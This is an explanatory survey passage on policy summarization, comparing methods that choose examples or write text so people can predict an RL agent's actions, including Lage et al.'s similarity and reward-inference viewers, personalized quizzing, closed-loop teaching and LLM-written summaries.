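A difference between two states' numbers adds more to the sum when the states are more similar. The random field in the method's name is a probability distribution over all possible assignments of numbers, proportional to $e^{-\beta E(f)}$. Lage and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, but any positive value would give the same predictions, since the assignment with the smallest sum is always the most probable.

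When the sum is at its minimum, the number of each unseen state is the average of the other states' numbers, weighted by the edges. A chain of four states shows how this works:

$$A - B - C - D$$

The summary shows $A$, where the agent takes action 1, and $D$, where it takes action 0. Because all three edges have the same weight, $B$'s number must be halfway between $A$'s 1 and $C$'s number, and $C$'s number must be halfway between $B$'s number and $D$'s 0. This gives 2/3 for $B$ and 1/3 for $C$. The simulated viewer predicts action 1 for numbers above 0.5 and action 0 otherwise, so it predicts 1 in $B$ and 0 in $C$.

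Zhu and colleagues also describe these numbers as the result of a random walk. The walk starts at $B$ and repeatedly moves along a randomly chosen edge until it arrives at a state in the summary. It reaches $A$ before $D$ with probability 2/3.

For a larger graph, a single matrix equation gives all the numbers at once:

$$\hat{\pi}_U = -L_{UU}^{-1}\, L_{UT}\, \hat{\pi}_T$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_T$ lists the known actions of the states in the summary, and $\hat{\pi}_U$ the numbers for the unseen states. $L$ is the *graph Laplacian*, a table with a row and a column for every state. Its diagonal contains the total weight of each state's edges, and its other entries are the weights of the individual edges with a minus sign. The subscripts select the part of the table that links unseen states with each other ($UU$) or with the summary ($UT$). For the chain, the equation is

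$$\hat{\pi}_U = -\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2/3 \\ 1/3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Most agents have more than two actions, so Lage and colleagues use a *one-vs-rest* scheme. They run the method once for each action, labeling that action 1 and all others 0. An unseen state may then get 0.7 for "left", 0.2 for "up" and 0.1 for "right", and the prediction is "left". The numbers for a state add up to 1, so at most one action can exceed 0.5, and sometimes none does, as with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The paper gives no rule for this case, though the action with the highest number would be the natural choice.

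In Medin and Schaffer's exemplar theory, a person compares the new item directly with the remembered ones, whereas in the random field, actions also spread through states that the summary doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues demonstrate this with points that form two intertwined spirals. They label only one point on each spiral, and the method correctly labels the other 184 by following the spirals, although many of these points are closer to the wrong labeled point. A series of HIV patients, each slightly sicker than the last, could link two very different patients in the same way. But a person who sees only the summary and the new patient doesn't know about the patients in between. This is less of a problem on the colored board, because viewers can see the whole board.

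### Choosing examples by counting errors

The algorithm builds the summary one example at a time, always adding the one that leaves the simulated viewer with the fewest wrong predictions. Lage and colleagues adapted it from a method for *active learning*, in which a learner decides which item it should ask a human to label next. The learner has to estimate how much each label would help because it doesn't know the answer in advance, whereas the designer of a summary knows the agent's action in every state and can count the errors.

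With $U$ as the set of state-action pairs outside the summary, and $e$ as the pair that the algorithm considers adding, the rule is

$$e^{*} = \arg\min_{e \in U} \; \sum_{(s, a) \in U \setminus \{e\}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat{\pi}_{+e}(s) \neq a\big]$$

where $\hat{\pi}_{+e}$ is the viewer's reconstruction after the algorithm has added $e$ to the summary. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The paper by Lage and colleagues prints $=$ in place of $\neq$. That version counts correct predictions, so the algorithm would look for the example that helps least. It is evidently a misprint, because the text says that the rule minimizes "the 0/1 loss", which is the number of errors.

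Suppose that the agent's true action in $C$ is 1. The viewer of the chain who has seen only $A$ and $D$ gets $C$ wrong, and the algorithm has two candidates for the next example:

| Example added | Number for the remaining state | Prediction | True action | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $B$, action 1 | $C$: 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $C$, action 1 | $B$: 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

It chooses $C$. (With the misprinted rule, it would choose $B$.)

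To pick 24 of the board's 81 tiles, the algorithm tries 1,668 additions, which is manageable because the random field is quick to update with each new example. The first pick is always a state in which the agent takes its most common action, since a viewer who has seen a single example predicts the same action everywhere. Later picks correct the resulting errors. Stopping early does less harm than it does with SCOT, the algorithm for reward-inferring viewers, because this algorithm considers how many states each pick affects. The examples are single states rather than trajectories because this viewer doesn't use what happens next.

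But choosing one example at a time can leave out what a designer wants to show. In a longer chain of seven states, for example, the agent takes action 1 everywhere except in the middle, where it mistakenly takes action 0. The summary shows both ends, so the viewer predicts action 1 throughout and makes one error. If the algorithm adds the middle state, the predicted values for its two neighbors drop to 1/3, and the viewer gets both wrong. Adding any other state leaves one error, so the algorithm adds a redundant state. The best solution is to show the middle state and both of its neighbors, but the algorithm misses it because it evaluates only one addition at a time. A similarity-based viewer can learn about an agent's isolated mistakes from examples, but a summary chosen to maximize his accuracy may leave those mistakes out.

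### What counts as similar

A reward-inferring viewer needs to know only a tile's color, but color alone is almost useless to a similarity-based viewer. The agent may step in opposite directions from two gray tiles that have blue on opposite sides. If color is the only feature, the two tiles are identical, so their edges to all the other tiles have the same weights and they get the same numbers. The simulated viewer then makes at most five different predictions for the 57 unseen tiles, one per color, whichever 24 examples it has seen.

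Lage and colleagues therefore added the colors of the neighboring tiles to the features of the similarity-based viewer. The four neighbors expand a tile's description from five numbers to 25, which distinguishes the two gray tiles. The description now covers tiles one step away, but it still leaves out a 100-point tile three steps away. For this reason, Lage and colleagues say the model lacks important spatial information on the board, where it did worse in simulation than the reward-inferring model.

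In their Pac-Man game, by contrast, the similarity-based viewer's features leave little to work out, because the researchers did much of the planning when they chose them. The agent goes to the nearest food it can reach without running into the ghost, and the features are the direction of the nearest food and whether a move in each direction would hit a wall or the ghost. A good result for the similarity-based model in this game is therefore weak evidence that plain matching is enough.

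The kernel matters as well. One of the two types that Lage and colleagues tried is the *radial basis function* (RBF) kernel, which in the form that Zhu and colleagues use is

$$v(x, x') = \exp\Big(-\sum_{d} \frac{(x_d - x'_d)^2}{\sigma_d^2}\Big)$$

The *length scale* $\sigma_d$ determines how quickly similarity falls as two states move apart on feature $d$. For example, a summary might describe patients by a single biomarker and show one at level 0 who gets a drug and two at levels 3 and 4 who do not. The viewer has to predict the treatment of a new patient at level 1. With a length scale of 1, the patient at level 0 outweighs the other two, and the number for "drug" is 0.95. With a length scale of 10, all three are about equally similar to the new patient, so the two without the drug outweigh the one with it, and the number falls to 0.35. A very short length scale makes the viewer copy the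 nearest example, while a very long one makes him predict the most common action in the summary. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage and colleagues simulated viewers of HIV treatment summaries with length scales of 1 and 10, and each did best with a summary that the algorithm had chosen for its own length scale. A designer who correctly assumes that people go by similarity can therefore still choose the wrong summary by assuming the wrong length scale.

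An RBF kernel has the same structure as similarity in exemplar theory. The exponential of a sum is a product, so every feature contributes its own factor between 0 and 1. *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* derives Medin and Schaffer's multiplication rule in a similar way, from similarity that decays exponentially with distance. Lage and colleagues also tried a polynomial kernel. On the board, its basic form of degree 2 is the square of the number of matching tiles. An example that matches the unseen tile and all four of its neighbors has a weight of 25, and one that matches on four of the five has a weight of 16, so two near matches outweigh a perfect one. In exemplar theory, with a factor of 0.2 per mismatch, the perfect match would outweigh the two near matches by 1 to 0.4. Lage and colleagues nonetheless used a polynomial kernel of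 degree 2 to choose the similarity summary they showed people for the board, and an RBF kernel with a length scale of 1 for the HIV patients.

They had picked these settings because the simulated viewer reconstructed the agent's policy well with them. The choice did not depend on whether people judge similarity in the same way. Zhu and colleagues show how much the settings can matter even without people. When their method learned a separate length scale for each of the 256 pixels in images of the digits 1 and 2, its accuracy rose from 94.7% to 98.0%. Separate length scales for each feature serve the same role as attention in Medin and Schaffer's theory, but nobody can set them for a human viewer. Some participants in the HIV study compared the heights of individual bars, while others compared the shape of the whole chart. If one patient's bars are all twice as tall as another's, the two match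 poorly by height but closely by shape.

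## The view that no single reasoning style should be assumed

Readers of the same HIV summary may disagree about which patients are alike, and some may ignore similarity and try to work out what the drugs are for. A designer who gives them all the same summary has to assume one kind of reader or find examples that work tolerably well for several. The designer can avoid this choice by questioning each viewer and choosing the next examples based on the answers, and Lage and colleagues called for summaries with a human in the loop. Another option is to describe more in words, such as the agent's habits or its reward, so that the viewer has less to infer.

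### A quiz between the examples

In *PPS*, Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024) present Personalized Policy Summarization, a method that alternates between quizzing the viewer and showing her examples. They tested it on two simulated robots, each in a ten-by-ten grid. One must dock at a charging station at the nearest odd-numbered door. The other carries out up to four rescue tasks in a fixed order, such as putting out a fire before clearing debris.

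The method needs a list of candidate policies, each a complete policy that a viewer might attribute to the robot. The docking robot's list has 32 entries, one for each combination of the five doors it might use. The rescue robot's list has 24, one for each order of the four tasks. The viewer's belief assigns a probability to each candidate, and the goal is to raise the probability of the true policy. That policy can come from any source and need not be optimal for any reward, which is an advantage over SCOT.

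Each quiz question shows a state and asks what the robot will do there. The algorithm assumes that the viewer picks one candidate at the start of a quiz, with a probability equal to her belief in it, and answers the whole quiz from that candidate. It then looks for the state $s_q$ in which her answer would reveal the most about her pick:

$$s_q = \arg\min_{s} H(h \mid a_U; s)$$

Here $h$ is the candidate she picked, $a_U$ is her answer, and $H$ is the *entropy*, which measures the remaining uncertainty. For example, four equally likely candidates, A to D, start with 2 bits of uncertainty, or two yes-or-no questions' worth.

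| What the candidates do in the state | Average uncertainty after her answer |
|---|---|
| All four go left | 2 bits |
| A, B and C go left, D goes right | 1.19 bits |
| A and B go left, C and D go right | 1 bit |
| Each takes a different action | 0 bits |

Asking a user what the agent would do in a given state can't show which candidate model fits that user if all the models predict the same answer, even if a wrong action there would be disastrous and HIGHLIGHTS would rank the state first.

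After the quiz, the algorithm finds the candidate that best explains the answers, $z$, and raises its estimate of her belief in that candidate. The paper derives the new estimate from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to express uncertainty about a list of probabilities. With the setting that Qian and colleagues chose for their experiments, the formula reduces to

$$b_{\text{new}}(\pi_i) = \tfrac{2}{3}\, b(\pi_i) + \tfrac{1}{3}\, \mathbb{1}[i = z]$$

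A quiz that points to A therefore raises the estimated belief in A from 0.25 to 0.5, and a second one raises it to 0.67. The latest quiz always gets a third of the weight, no matter how many came before. If a viewer wavers between A and B, the estimate will keep moving back and forth with her answers. If she leans only slightly toward A but always answers from it, the estimated belief in A will soon be close to 1.

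The method then shows her a few examples, each an animation of the robot's behavior from a chosen state. A viewer who understands an example $e$ revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, so a candidate loses probability if it makes the robot's action unlikely. To allow for a viewer who doesn't understand, the method includes a *probability of comprehension*, $p_c$:

$$b(\pi_i \mid e) = p_c\, P(\pi_i \mid e \text{ understood}) + (1 - p_c)\, b(\pi_i)$$

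This probability starts at 0.5, and after each quiz it becomes the share of questions she has answered correctly so far. Suppose A is the true policy and an example shows an action that only A and B would take. If she understands it, her belief in A rises from 0.25 to 0.5. With $p_c$ at 0.5, the algorithm's estimate of her new belief is only 0.375. The algorithm calculates this estimate for the possible examples, chooses the one that gives the highest belief in the true policy, and repeats the process from the new estimate. This greedy choice can miss the best combination of examples, but it is quick enough to run while the viewer waits.

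The probability of comprehension is the same for every example, so it can affect only the examples chosen after the first. Candidates that the first example should have ruled out keep some probability, so the algorithm may show another example to rule them out.

### Simulated viewers and real ones

Qian and colleagues simulated six kinds of viewer for each robot. Some put a probability of 0.7 on one policy, which could be the true one, a very similar one or a very different one. Others split the 0.7 equally between two policies. The algorithm estimated the viewers' beliefs acceptably well after about three quizzes of four questions each. In another simulation, the robot's policy changed partway through, as it might after a software update, and a simulated viewer learned the new policy faster with the algorithm than with a version that asked no questions.

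However, these viewers revise their beliefs with the same formula that the algorithm uses to predict them, so the extraction and reconstruction models match by design. The simulations therefore show only that the method works on the kind of viewer it assumes.

The preliminary study with people tested whether the quizzes could reveal a known belief. Its 33 online participants read a short description of each robot's objective, such as going to the closest door but avoiding door 4, then answered three quizzes with 12 questions in total. The description matched one of the candidates, but the algorithm's input did not indicate which one.

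| | Rescue robot | Docking robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers, out of 12 | 9.09 | 5.97 |
| People for whom it identified the true policy | 12 | 2 |
| People for whom it identified a near-identical policy | 7 | 12 |
| Everyone else | 14 | 19 |

The near-identical policies took the same action as the true one in about 96% of states. Random guessing would have found the true policy for about one person with either robot, so finding it for two people with the docking robot is hardly better than chance, though the 12 near misses suggest that the quizzes provided some useful information. It is also unclear how many of the failures were due to the algorithm. The "true" policy was the one in the description, and people who answered half the questions wrongly may have had a different policy in mind, which the algorithm could have inferred correctly.

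The controlled study was conducted in person with 30 Rice University students, 15 in each condition. Everyone first saw the same six examples of an old policy and answered quizzes about it. They were then told that a software update might have changed the robot's behavior. They saw three examples of the new policy, took two short quizzes, and saw three more examples. Neither group learned whether their answers were right, and the answers affected the choice of examples only in the personalized condition.

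In part of the final test, participants ranked the robot's objectives and deleted false ones from a list. The personalized group scored 86.15% on these questions for the docking robot, compared with 70.77% in the other group, and 88.46% compared with 76.92% for the rescue robot. Qian and colleagues call this improvement significant but report no test statistic or p-value, a serious omission with only 15 people per group. Participants also answered questions about the robot's next action and about what they should do when working beside it. These questions come closer to measuring reconstruction accuracy. The personalized group did better on them too, but Qian and colleagues show the scores only in a chart and do not claim that the difference is significant. The study therefore gives better evidence that personalized examples help people learn a robot's objectives than that they help people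 predict its actions.

### What the quizzes leave out

Personalized Policy Summarization estimates what a viewer believes, but not how she generalizes. The list of candidates determines that in advance, because when she gives up a candidate, she also gives up its predictions in every other state. In both tasks, the candidates differ in which doors the robot may use or the order in which it does its work, so the simulated viewer reasons much like someone who infers a goal.

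A similarity-based viewer does not fit this description, because he has no complete policy in mind that an example could confirm or refute. Each example changes what he predicts in similar states, and a fixed list can't include a policy that changes with the examples. If he understands every animation but gets a quiz question wrong because the new state resembles the wrong example, the algorithm lowers $p_c$ as if he had not understood. Qian and colleagues concede that their candidates may not capture what users assume, and they call for comparisons with other user models.

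Listing the candidates can also be difficult. A designer who knew the colored board's five reward values could list 120 candidates, one for each way to assign the values to the colors. But it is hard to say which treatment policies a layperson would consider for the HIV agent.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, openly assume a reasoning style in which the viewer infers a reward. They use tests to track what she believes about the reward's weights. One of their robots delivers packages and sometimes makes a detour around mud. Each detour implies a halfspace constraint on the reward weights, as in SCOT, but Lee and colleagues apply it less strictly. They represent the viewer's belief as a *particle filter*, a cloud of possible weight settings. Settings that satisfy the constraint keep their weight in the cloud, and the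 others lose more of it the further they are from satisfying it. The cloud can therefore recover when a test shows that she did not learn what a demonstration should have taught her. The group's earlier methods, which assumed exact inverse reinforcement learning, could not handle such conflicts well.

The case for tracking beliefs comes partly from those earlier methods. In *Improving the Transparency of Agent Decision Making to Humans Using Demonstrations*, Lee (2024) reports that people rated the demonstrations most informative to an IRL learner as the least informative. He argues that how informative a demonstration is depends on what the viewer already expects. But in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, when Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022) used a model of the viewer's expectations to choose demonstrations, without tests along the way, people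 did better on difficult questions and worse on easy ones, perhaps because the lessons moved too quickly past the basics.

In the closed-loop version, each lesson consists of a few demonstrations followed by a test. A viewer who gets an answer wrong sees the correct path, then another demonstration chosen for that mistake, then another test. Lee and colleagues compared three groups of 68 people, who saw the same median number of demonstrations and tests. They measured *regret*, the reward that people's predicted paths lost relative to the robot's best path, in environments that the participants had not seen before:

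| Teaching | Mean regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations chosen in advance | 0.42 |
| The same with tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| Full loop with further demonstrations and tests | 0.24 |

The full-loop group had 43% lower regret than the fixed-demonstrations group, a significant difference (p = .027). The middle group did not differ significantly from either. Most of the benefit came from the harder of the two tasks, where regret was 0.33 with the full loop and 0.62 with fixed demonstrations.

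This is stronger evidence than Qian and colleagues provide, since it comes from a larger sample, with full statistics, and from predictions of whole paths in new places. But it does not show that the participants inferred a reward, because a correction also helps a similarity-based viewer by adding an example to copy. Testing whether the reward model itself helped would require giving another group the same tests and corrections, with demonstrations chosen for a different kind of viewer. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) still uses the particle filter, to plan a fixed sequence of lessons that targets misconceptions common in a group.

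### Estimating the reasoning style itself

No published summary method seems to determine whether a particular viewer infers rewards or relies on similarity. The closest work is probably *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019). Its robot keeps a probability for each of several learning strategies a person might use and updates these probabilities as it teaches.

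In one example, a robot reaches for either a cup or a plate and has to show a simulated onlooker which one. Some onlookers learn this best from a direct movement, and others from an exaggerated one. The robot starts with a slightly exaggerated movement, which works reasonably well for both. It then compares how the onlooker's belief changed with the change each learning strategy would predict, and gradually adapts its movements. After about five movements, it taught as well as a robot given the onlooker's strategy from the start, even when it began with a wrong estimate of how common each strategy was.

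These results come only from simulation, and the simulated people report their exact beliefs after every movement, which no real viewer could do. Both kinds of learner are also Bayesians who infer a goal, and they differ only in how they expect a robot with a given goal to move. *Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) also sorts people into types and identifies a new user's type during the interaction. But those types differ in what people believe about the task, such as whether a puddle would break the robot, so the system doesn't detect reasoning styles either.

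The same approach could in principle distinguish the two styles. The gray tile with blue to its left would be a suitable question because a viewer who infers a reward should say "left", while one who matches the color of the agent's tile should say "right". Suppose viewers of each kind give the expected answer 80% of the time, and the designer initially considers the two kinds equally likely. After one answer of "left", the probability that the viewer infers a reward is 80%. After a second such answer to a similar question, it is 94%.

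The calculation looks easy because it assumes that the viewer keeps to one style. Losey and O'Malley make the same assumption, although they say that their method could give less weight to older answers if people change. A person might work out the agent's goal when the route is short and copy the nearest example when it is long. An estimate that ignores route length would then predict her next answer poorly. The designer would also need a specific model of similarity, since a viewer who considers the neighboring tiles might say "left" without thinking about rewards.

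### Summaries in words

A written summary can describe a pattern that people shown only examples would have to find for themselves. SySLLM, which Sahar Admoni and colleagues describe in *From Actions to Words*, writes such summaries with a large language model. It first records the agent's behavior, over 50 episodes in most of their tests. A program then translates each observation and action into a sentence saying, for instance, that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left and moves forward. The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives these sentences with a description of the environment and its objectives, and writes a short account of how the agent behaves. If the record is too long, the model summarizes it in parts and then summarizes those summaries.

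The model's output varies, so it writes several versions of the summary. SySLLM converts each version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists, and keeps a version at a middling distance from the average. This is meant to give a summary that covers the general pattern without losing the details.

According to the summary, an agent that could see only a small area around it kept to the wall on its right until it met an obstacle, and reacted only to nearby objects. A similarity-based viewer would need many clips to learn this rule, and a reward-inferring viewer might never consider it, because following a wall is a habit rather than a goal.

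However, the language model still has to generalize from the agent's behavior. It may describe a habit in one case and a purpose in another, and the reader can't easily tell whether the record supports its choice. To check the summaries, Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. On average, SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of these experts' points, and the experts supported 84% of SySLLM's points, with half credit for partial matches. The experts unanimously rejected its claim that one agent frequently checked for walls. GPT-4 Turbo was already an old model when the paper appeared in 2026, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

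A summary that experts agree with may still describe the policy incorrectly, because the experts also had to interpret what they saw. One agent, in the survival game Crafter, picked every action at random. SySLLM described it as having a poor survival strategy and a "lack of strategic adaptation and learning from past failures". A reader might picture an agent that tries to survive but does it badly. The experts' support for this summary was 93%, the highest of any.

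The user study had 192 participants and compared the text with video clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The agents had to find a key and unlock a door. In the first task, people watched a two-minute video of an agent and then rated both kinds of summary. Most (75.5%) chose the text, and some said it explained why the agent acted as it did. In the second task, each person received only one kind of summary and had to pick the agent it described from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly for any of the three agents. However, people who read the text were more confident in their choice for the agent with the small field of view.

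The first task measured preference, and the second only required people to recognize behavior that was already on the screen. Neither required them to predict an action in a new state. The three agents also behaved very differently from one another, and one moved at random. The study shows that most people prefer the text, but not whether they could use it to reconstruct the policy.

### Stating the reward

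A designer who wants viewers to infer a reward could instead tell them what it is. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) treats policy summaries as one of several indirect ways to convey a reward, along with demonstrations of the robot's best and worst behavior. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compares several direct and indirect explanations in experiments with people.

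Giving people the reward directly was effective whether the reward had few features or many, but people reported a higher workload when they received all or nearly all of the reward information. Describing the reward in more abstract terms worked better than the remaining methods and reduced the workload when the reward was complex. The study measured how well people understood the reward, but they would still have to plan from it to predict an agent's actions.

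In the preliminary study by Qian and colleagues, participants had read what the docking robot was trying to do, yet they predicted its action correctly only about half the time. Some may not have paid attention, and the quizzes favored states in which the candidate policies disagree. But the description also left out details that determine the next action. For instance, when the robot has to both move forward and turn, it always moves forward first. Nobody could infer this from the statement that it goes to the closest door, but an example could show it in a few seconds.

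Readers can also learn little from a stated reward about how well an agent pursues it. The three agents in the SySLLM user study had the same task and reward, so a summary that gave only the reward would be identical for all three. But one agent unlocked the door in 93% of episodes, the one with the small field of view did so in 77%, and the random one never did.

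## What a wrong assumption costs in simulation

An agent on a row of seven tiles, numbered 1 to 7, walks to tile 4 and stays there. It steps right on tiles 1 to 3 and left on tiles 5 to 7. A summary shows its action on two of the tiles, and a viewer has to predict its action on the other five. One viewer infers the agent's reward. She knows that the agent is rewarded for being on one particular tile, and she initially considers all seven equally likely. Another viewer relies on similarity and copies the action from the nearest tile in the summary.

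When the summary shows tiles 4 and 5, the first viewer sees the agent stay on 4, concludes that 4 is the goal, and correctly predicts the agent's action on all five unseen tiles. The second viewer wrongly copies "stay" to tiles 1, 2 and 3, and correctly copies "left" to tiles 6 and 7.

Tiles 2 and 6 suit the second viewer better. He copies "right" to tiles 1 and 3 and "left" to tiles 5 and 7, and he misses only tile 4, where neither action is correct. But the first viewer can now conclude only that the goal is tile 3, 4 or 5. She gets every unseen tile right if she picks 4, but two wrong if she picks 3 or 5. On average, she is right on 11/15 of the unseen tiles, or 73%.

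| Tiles shown | First viewer (infers the goal) | Second viewer (copies the nearest tile) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 2 and 6 | 11/15 on average | 4 of 5 |
| 3 and 5 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

With a third tile, the designer can serve both viewers fully by showing 3, 4 and 5. With only two tiles, showing 3 and 5 is as good as possible for each viewer. The agent steps right on 3 and left on 5, so the goal must be 4, and the second viewer misses only one of the five tiles, which is the best he can do with two. Six other pairs serve him equally well, but none of them identifies the goal. An algorithm that considers only the second viewer has no reason to prefer 3 and 5 to those six.

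A wrong assumption about the viewer can therefore be expensive or free, depending on which examples the algorithm happens to choose.

### Three simulated worlds

Lage and colleagues measured the effect of assuming the wrong user model for three agents. They chose summaries of each agent with both of their algorithms, gave every summary to both simulated viewers, and compared the viewers' reconstructions with the agent's true policy.

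The three agents were the one on the colored board, the one that treats HIV patients, and one that plays Pac-Man on a six-by-seven grid. The grid has one food pellet in the middle, walled on three sides, and one ghost that always moves toward Pac-Man.

| | Colored board | Pac-Man | HIV treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the policy comes from | Computed from the rewards | A fixed rule: go to the nearest food that can be reached without hitting the ghost | Learned from simulated patients |
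| What the reward-inferring viewer knows about a state | Color of the tile | Distance to the nearest food, whether Pac-Man eats, whether the ghost catches him | Six biomarkers, sorted into 100 clusters |
| What the similarity-based viewer knows about a state | Colors of the tile and its neighbors | Direction of the nearest food, whether a move in each direction hits a wall or the ghost | Six biomarkers |
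| States in the summary | 24 | 12 | 24 |

The clusters did not disadvantage the reward-inferring viewer much. Lage and colleagues found that the agent takes the most common action in a patient state's cluster more than 95% of the time.

To choose the summary size, they tested summaries of 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 states. They also tested six versions of the similarity-based viewer, with different kernels and settings, and trajectories of one to four states for the reward-inferring viewer. At this stage, each viewer saw only summaries chosen for it. For Pac-Man and HIV, they used the smallest size beyond which the same versions remained the best performers. That rule did not work for the board because the similarity-based viewer kept improving as the summary grew, so they chose 24 states based on the reward-inferring viewer alone. A larger summary would have raised the similarity-based viewer's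 score, so its disadvantage on the board partly results from this choice.

The results are averages over 75 runs of each combination of summary and viewer, scored by both accuracy and the difference in value. On the board and in Pac-Man, accuracy was measured on every state outside the summary. For HIV, it was measured on the unseen states from five simulated courses of treatment with 200 steps each. A patient's state at one step probably resembles the state at the next, which would make these states easier to predict by matching than states drawn at random from all possible patients.

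### When the summary fits the viewer

With the right summary for each viewer, neither model was better everywhere:

| | More accurate viewer | Viewer with the smaller difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| Colored board | Reward-inferring | Reward-inferring |
| Pac-Man | Similarity-based | About equal |
| HIV treatment | Similarity-based | Similarity-based |

Lage and colleagues attribute this to how well each model can represent the agent's policy. The board agent plans from a reward for each color, so a viewer who infers those rewards can reproduce its policy perfectly. The similarity-based viewer's features suit Pac-Man much better than the board. The ranking therefore doesn't show which viewer is more like a person.

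### When it does not

Each viewer usually did best with the summary chosen for it, even the viewer that was weaker overall. On the board, for example, the similarity-based viewer was less accurate than the reward-inferring one, and a reward-inference summary made it even less accurate.

Part of this result was almost certain in advance. The algorithm for similarity-based viewers directly minimizes their errors, so examples chosen for another purpose were unlikely to work better. Lage and colleagues also picked the settings that performed best in matched tests, which slightly favors the matched combinations. The result for reward-inferring viewers is more informative, because the algorithm for them never runs the viewer and could have failed to help it. Beyond that, the simulations are useful mainly for showing how much a mismatch increases errors and when it doesn't.

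There were two such cases. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring viewer did about as well with a similarity summary as with its own on both measures, probably because this agent's reward is easy to infer. *Toward Robust Summarization of Agent Policies*, a set of slides by Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues on the same experiments, gives the Pac-Man reward as the sum of a term for pellets and a term for ghosts, but shows three question marks for the reward in the HIV simulator. Almost any dozen examples of the Pac-Man agent seeking pellets and avoiding a ghost may be enough to infer both terms.

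The other exception was in HIV treatment. When the similarity-based viewer saw a reward-inference summary made of four-state trajectories, it predicted many actions wrongly, but the policy it reconstructed earned nearly the same total reward as the true policy. Its errors must have been mostly in states where the choice of drug made little difference, or have canceled out over a course of treatment. A doctor using the reconstruction to predict how patients will fare under the agent would lose little, but a nurse using it to prepare the next dose would often have the wrong drug ready.

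The sizes of the value differences are hard to interpret. Lage and colleagues rescaled them to a range of 0 to 1 because the raw numbers mean little to a reader. A difference near 1 is large compared with the others for that agent, but it may be small compared with the agent's total reward.

Lage and colleagues also report the average accuracies as shades of color in a grid. In the slides, they label the color scale at 0.3 and 0.9 for the board and at 0.7 and 0.9 for Pac-Man and HIV, which gives a rough idea of the range. The wrong summary therefore seems to have lowered accuracy much more on the board than in the other two worlds.

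Some of that loss may come from differences in features rather than in reasoning. On the board and in Pac-Man, the two viewers described the same state with different features, so a mismatch changed both the features and the reasoning. For example, a similarity summary for the board uses tiles chosen to represent different arrangements of neighboring colors, but that variety doesn't help a reward-inferring viewer who ignores the neighbors. Separating the two causes would require rerunning the test with the same features for both viewers. HIV treatment is the cleanest of the three comparisons because both viewers started from the same six biomarkers, although one used the clustered version. The average loss there was apparently modest.

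### An earlier round of simulations

In the earlier *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the same three agents, but used 20 repetitions instead of 75 and measured only accuracy. The summaries had 48 states for the board and 24 for each of the others, so the board and Pac-Man viewers saw twice as many examples as in the later paper.

Here, too, every viewer was most accurate with its own summary. But the earlier paper puts more weight on how much worse the other summaries were, which varied. In Pac-Man, the similarity-based viewer was more accurate with a reward-inference summary made of two-state trajectories than with one made of longer trajectories. In HIV treatment, it was more accurate with two-state and three-state trajectories than with four-state ones. This was true of both versions of the viewer, with length scales of 1 and 10.

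The length scale also affected the reward-inferring viewer, which reconstructed the HIV policy more accurately from a summary chosen for a length scale of 10 than from one chosen for a length scale of 1. Both summaries assume a similarity-based viewer, so a designer who makes that assumption still has to choose a length scale, and that choice can affect viewers who infer rewards instead.

Variety plausibly explains the advantage of short trajectories. With 24 states to show, the designer can fit twelve trajectories of two states but only six of four. States in the same trajectory tend to resemble each other, and a viewer who copies from similar states gains little from seeing four near-identical patients in a row. Lage and colleagues do not test this explanation, and it need not hold for every agent, since four consecutive tiles on the board can have four different colors.

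In the board simulations, no summary worked well for both viewers, even though 48 examples cover more than half of the 81 tiles. A wrong assumption about the viewer can therefore do harm even when the viewer sees most of what the agent does.

The later paper describes matching as the most effective strategy, and the earlier one describes some summaries as robust to a mismatch. These findings are compatible because a summary can be second best for a viewer and still be good, as some were in Pac-Man and HIV treatment. The two papers cover only three agents and largely share the same authors, algorithms and simulated viewers, so the second set of results is more a check on the settings than an independent replication.

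### Accuracy for four particular summaries

Exact numbers are available for one pair of summaries per agent, on the board and in HIV treatment. Lage and colleagues chose these four summaries for their study with people. The HIV summaries have only 12 states. These are the simulated viewers' accuracies on all states outside the summary:

| Agent | Summary | Reward-inferring viewer | Similarity-based viewer |
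|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | Reward-inference | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| HIV treatment | Similarity | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Colored board | Reward-inference | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Colored board | Similarity | 0.20 | 0.63 |

The effect of a wrong assumption is the difference between how well the same viewer does with the right summary and with the wrong one. In HIV treatment, the similarity-based viewer does 13 percentage points worse with the wrong summary, and the reward-inferring viewer does 47 points worse. On the board, the differences are 39 and 71 points.

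The board agent has five possible actions, so a viewer who guesses at random is right 20% of the time. With the wrong summary, both viewers predict the other 57 tiles at or near that level, even though they have seen 24 correct examples. The HIV agent has four actions, so random guessing is right 25% of the time, and both viewers stay clearly above that.

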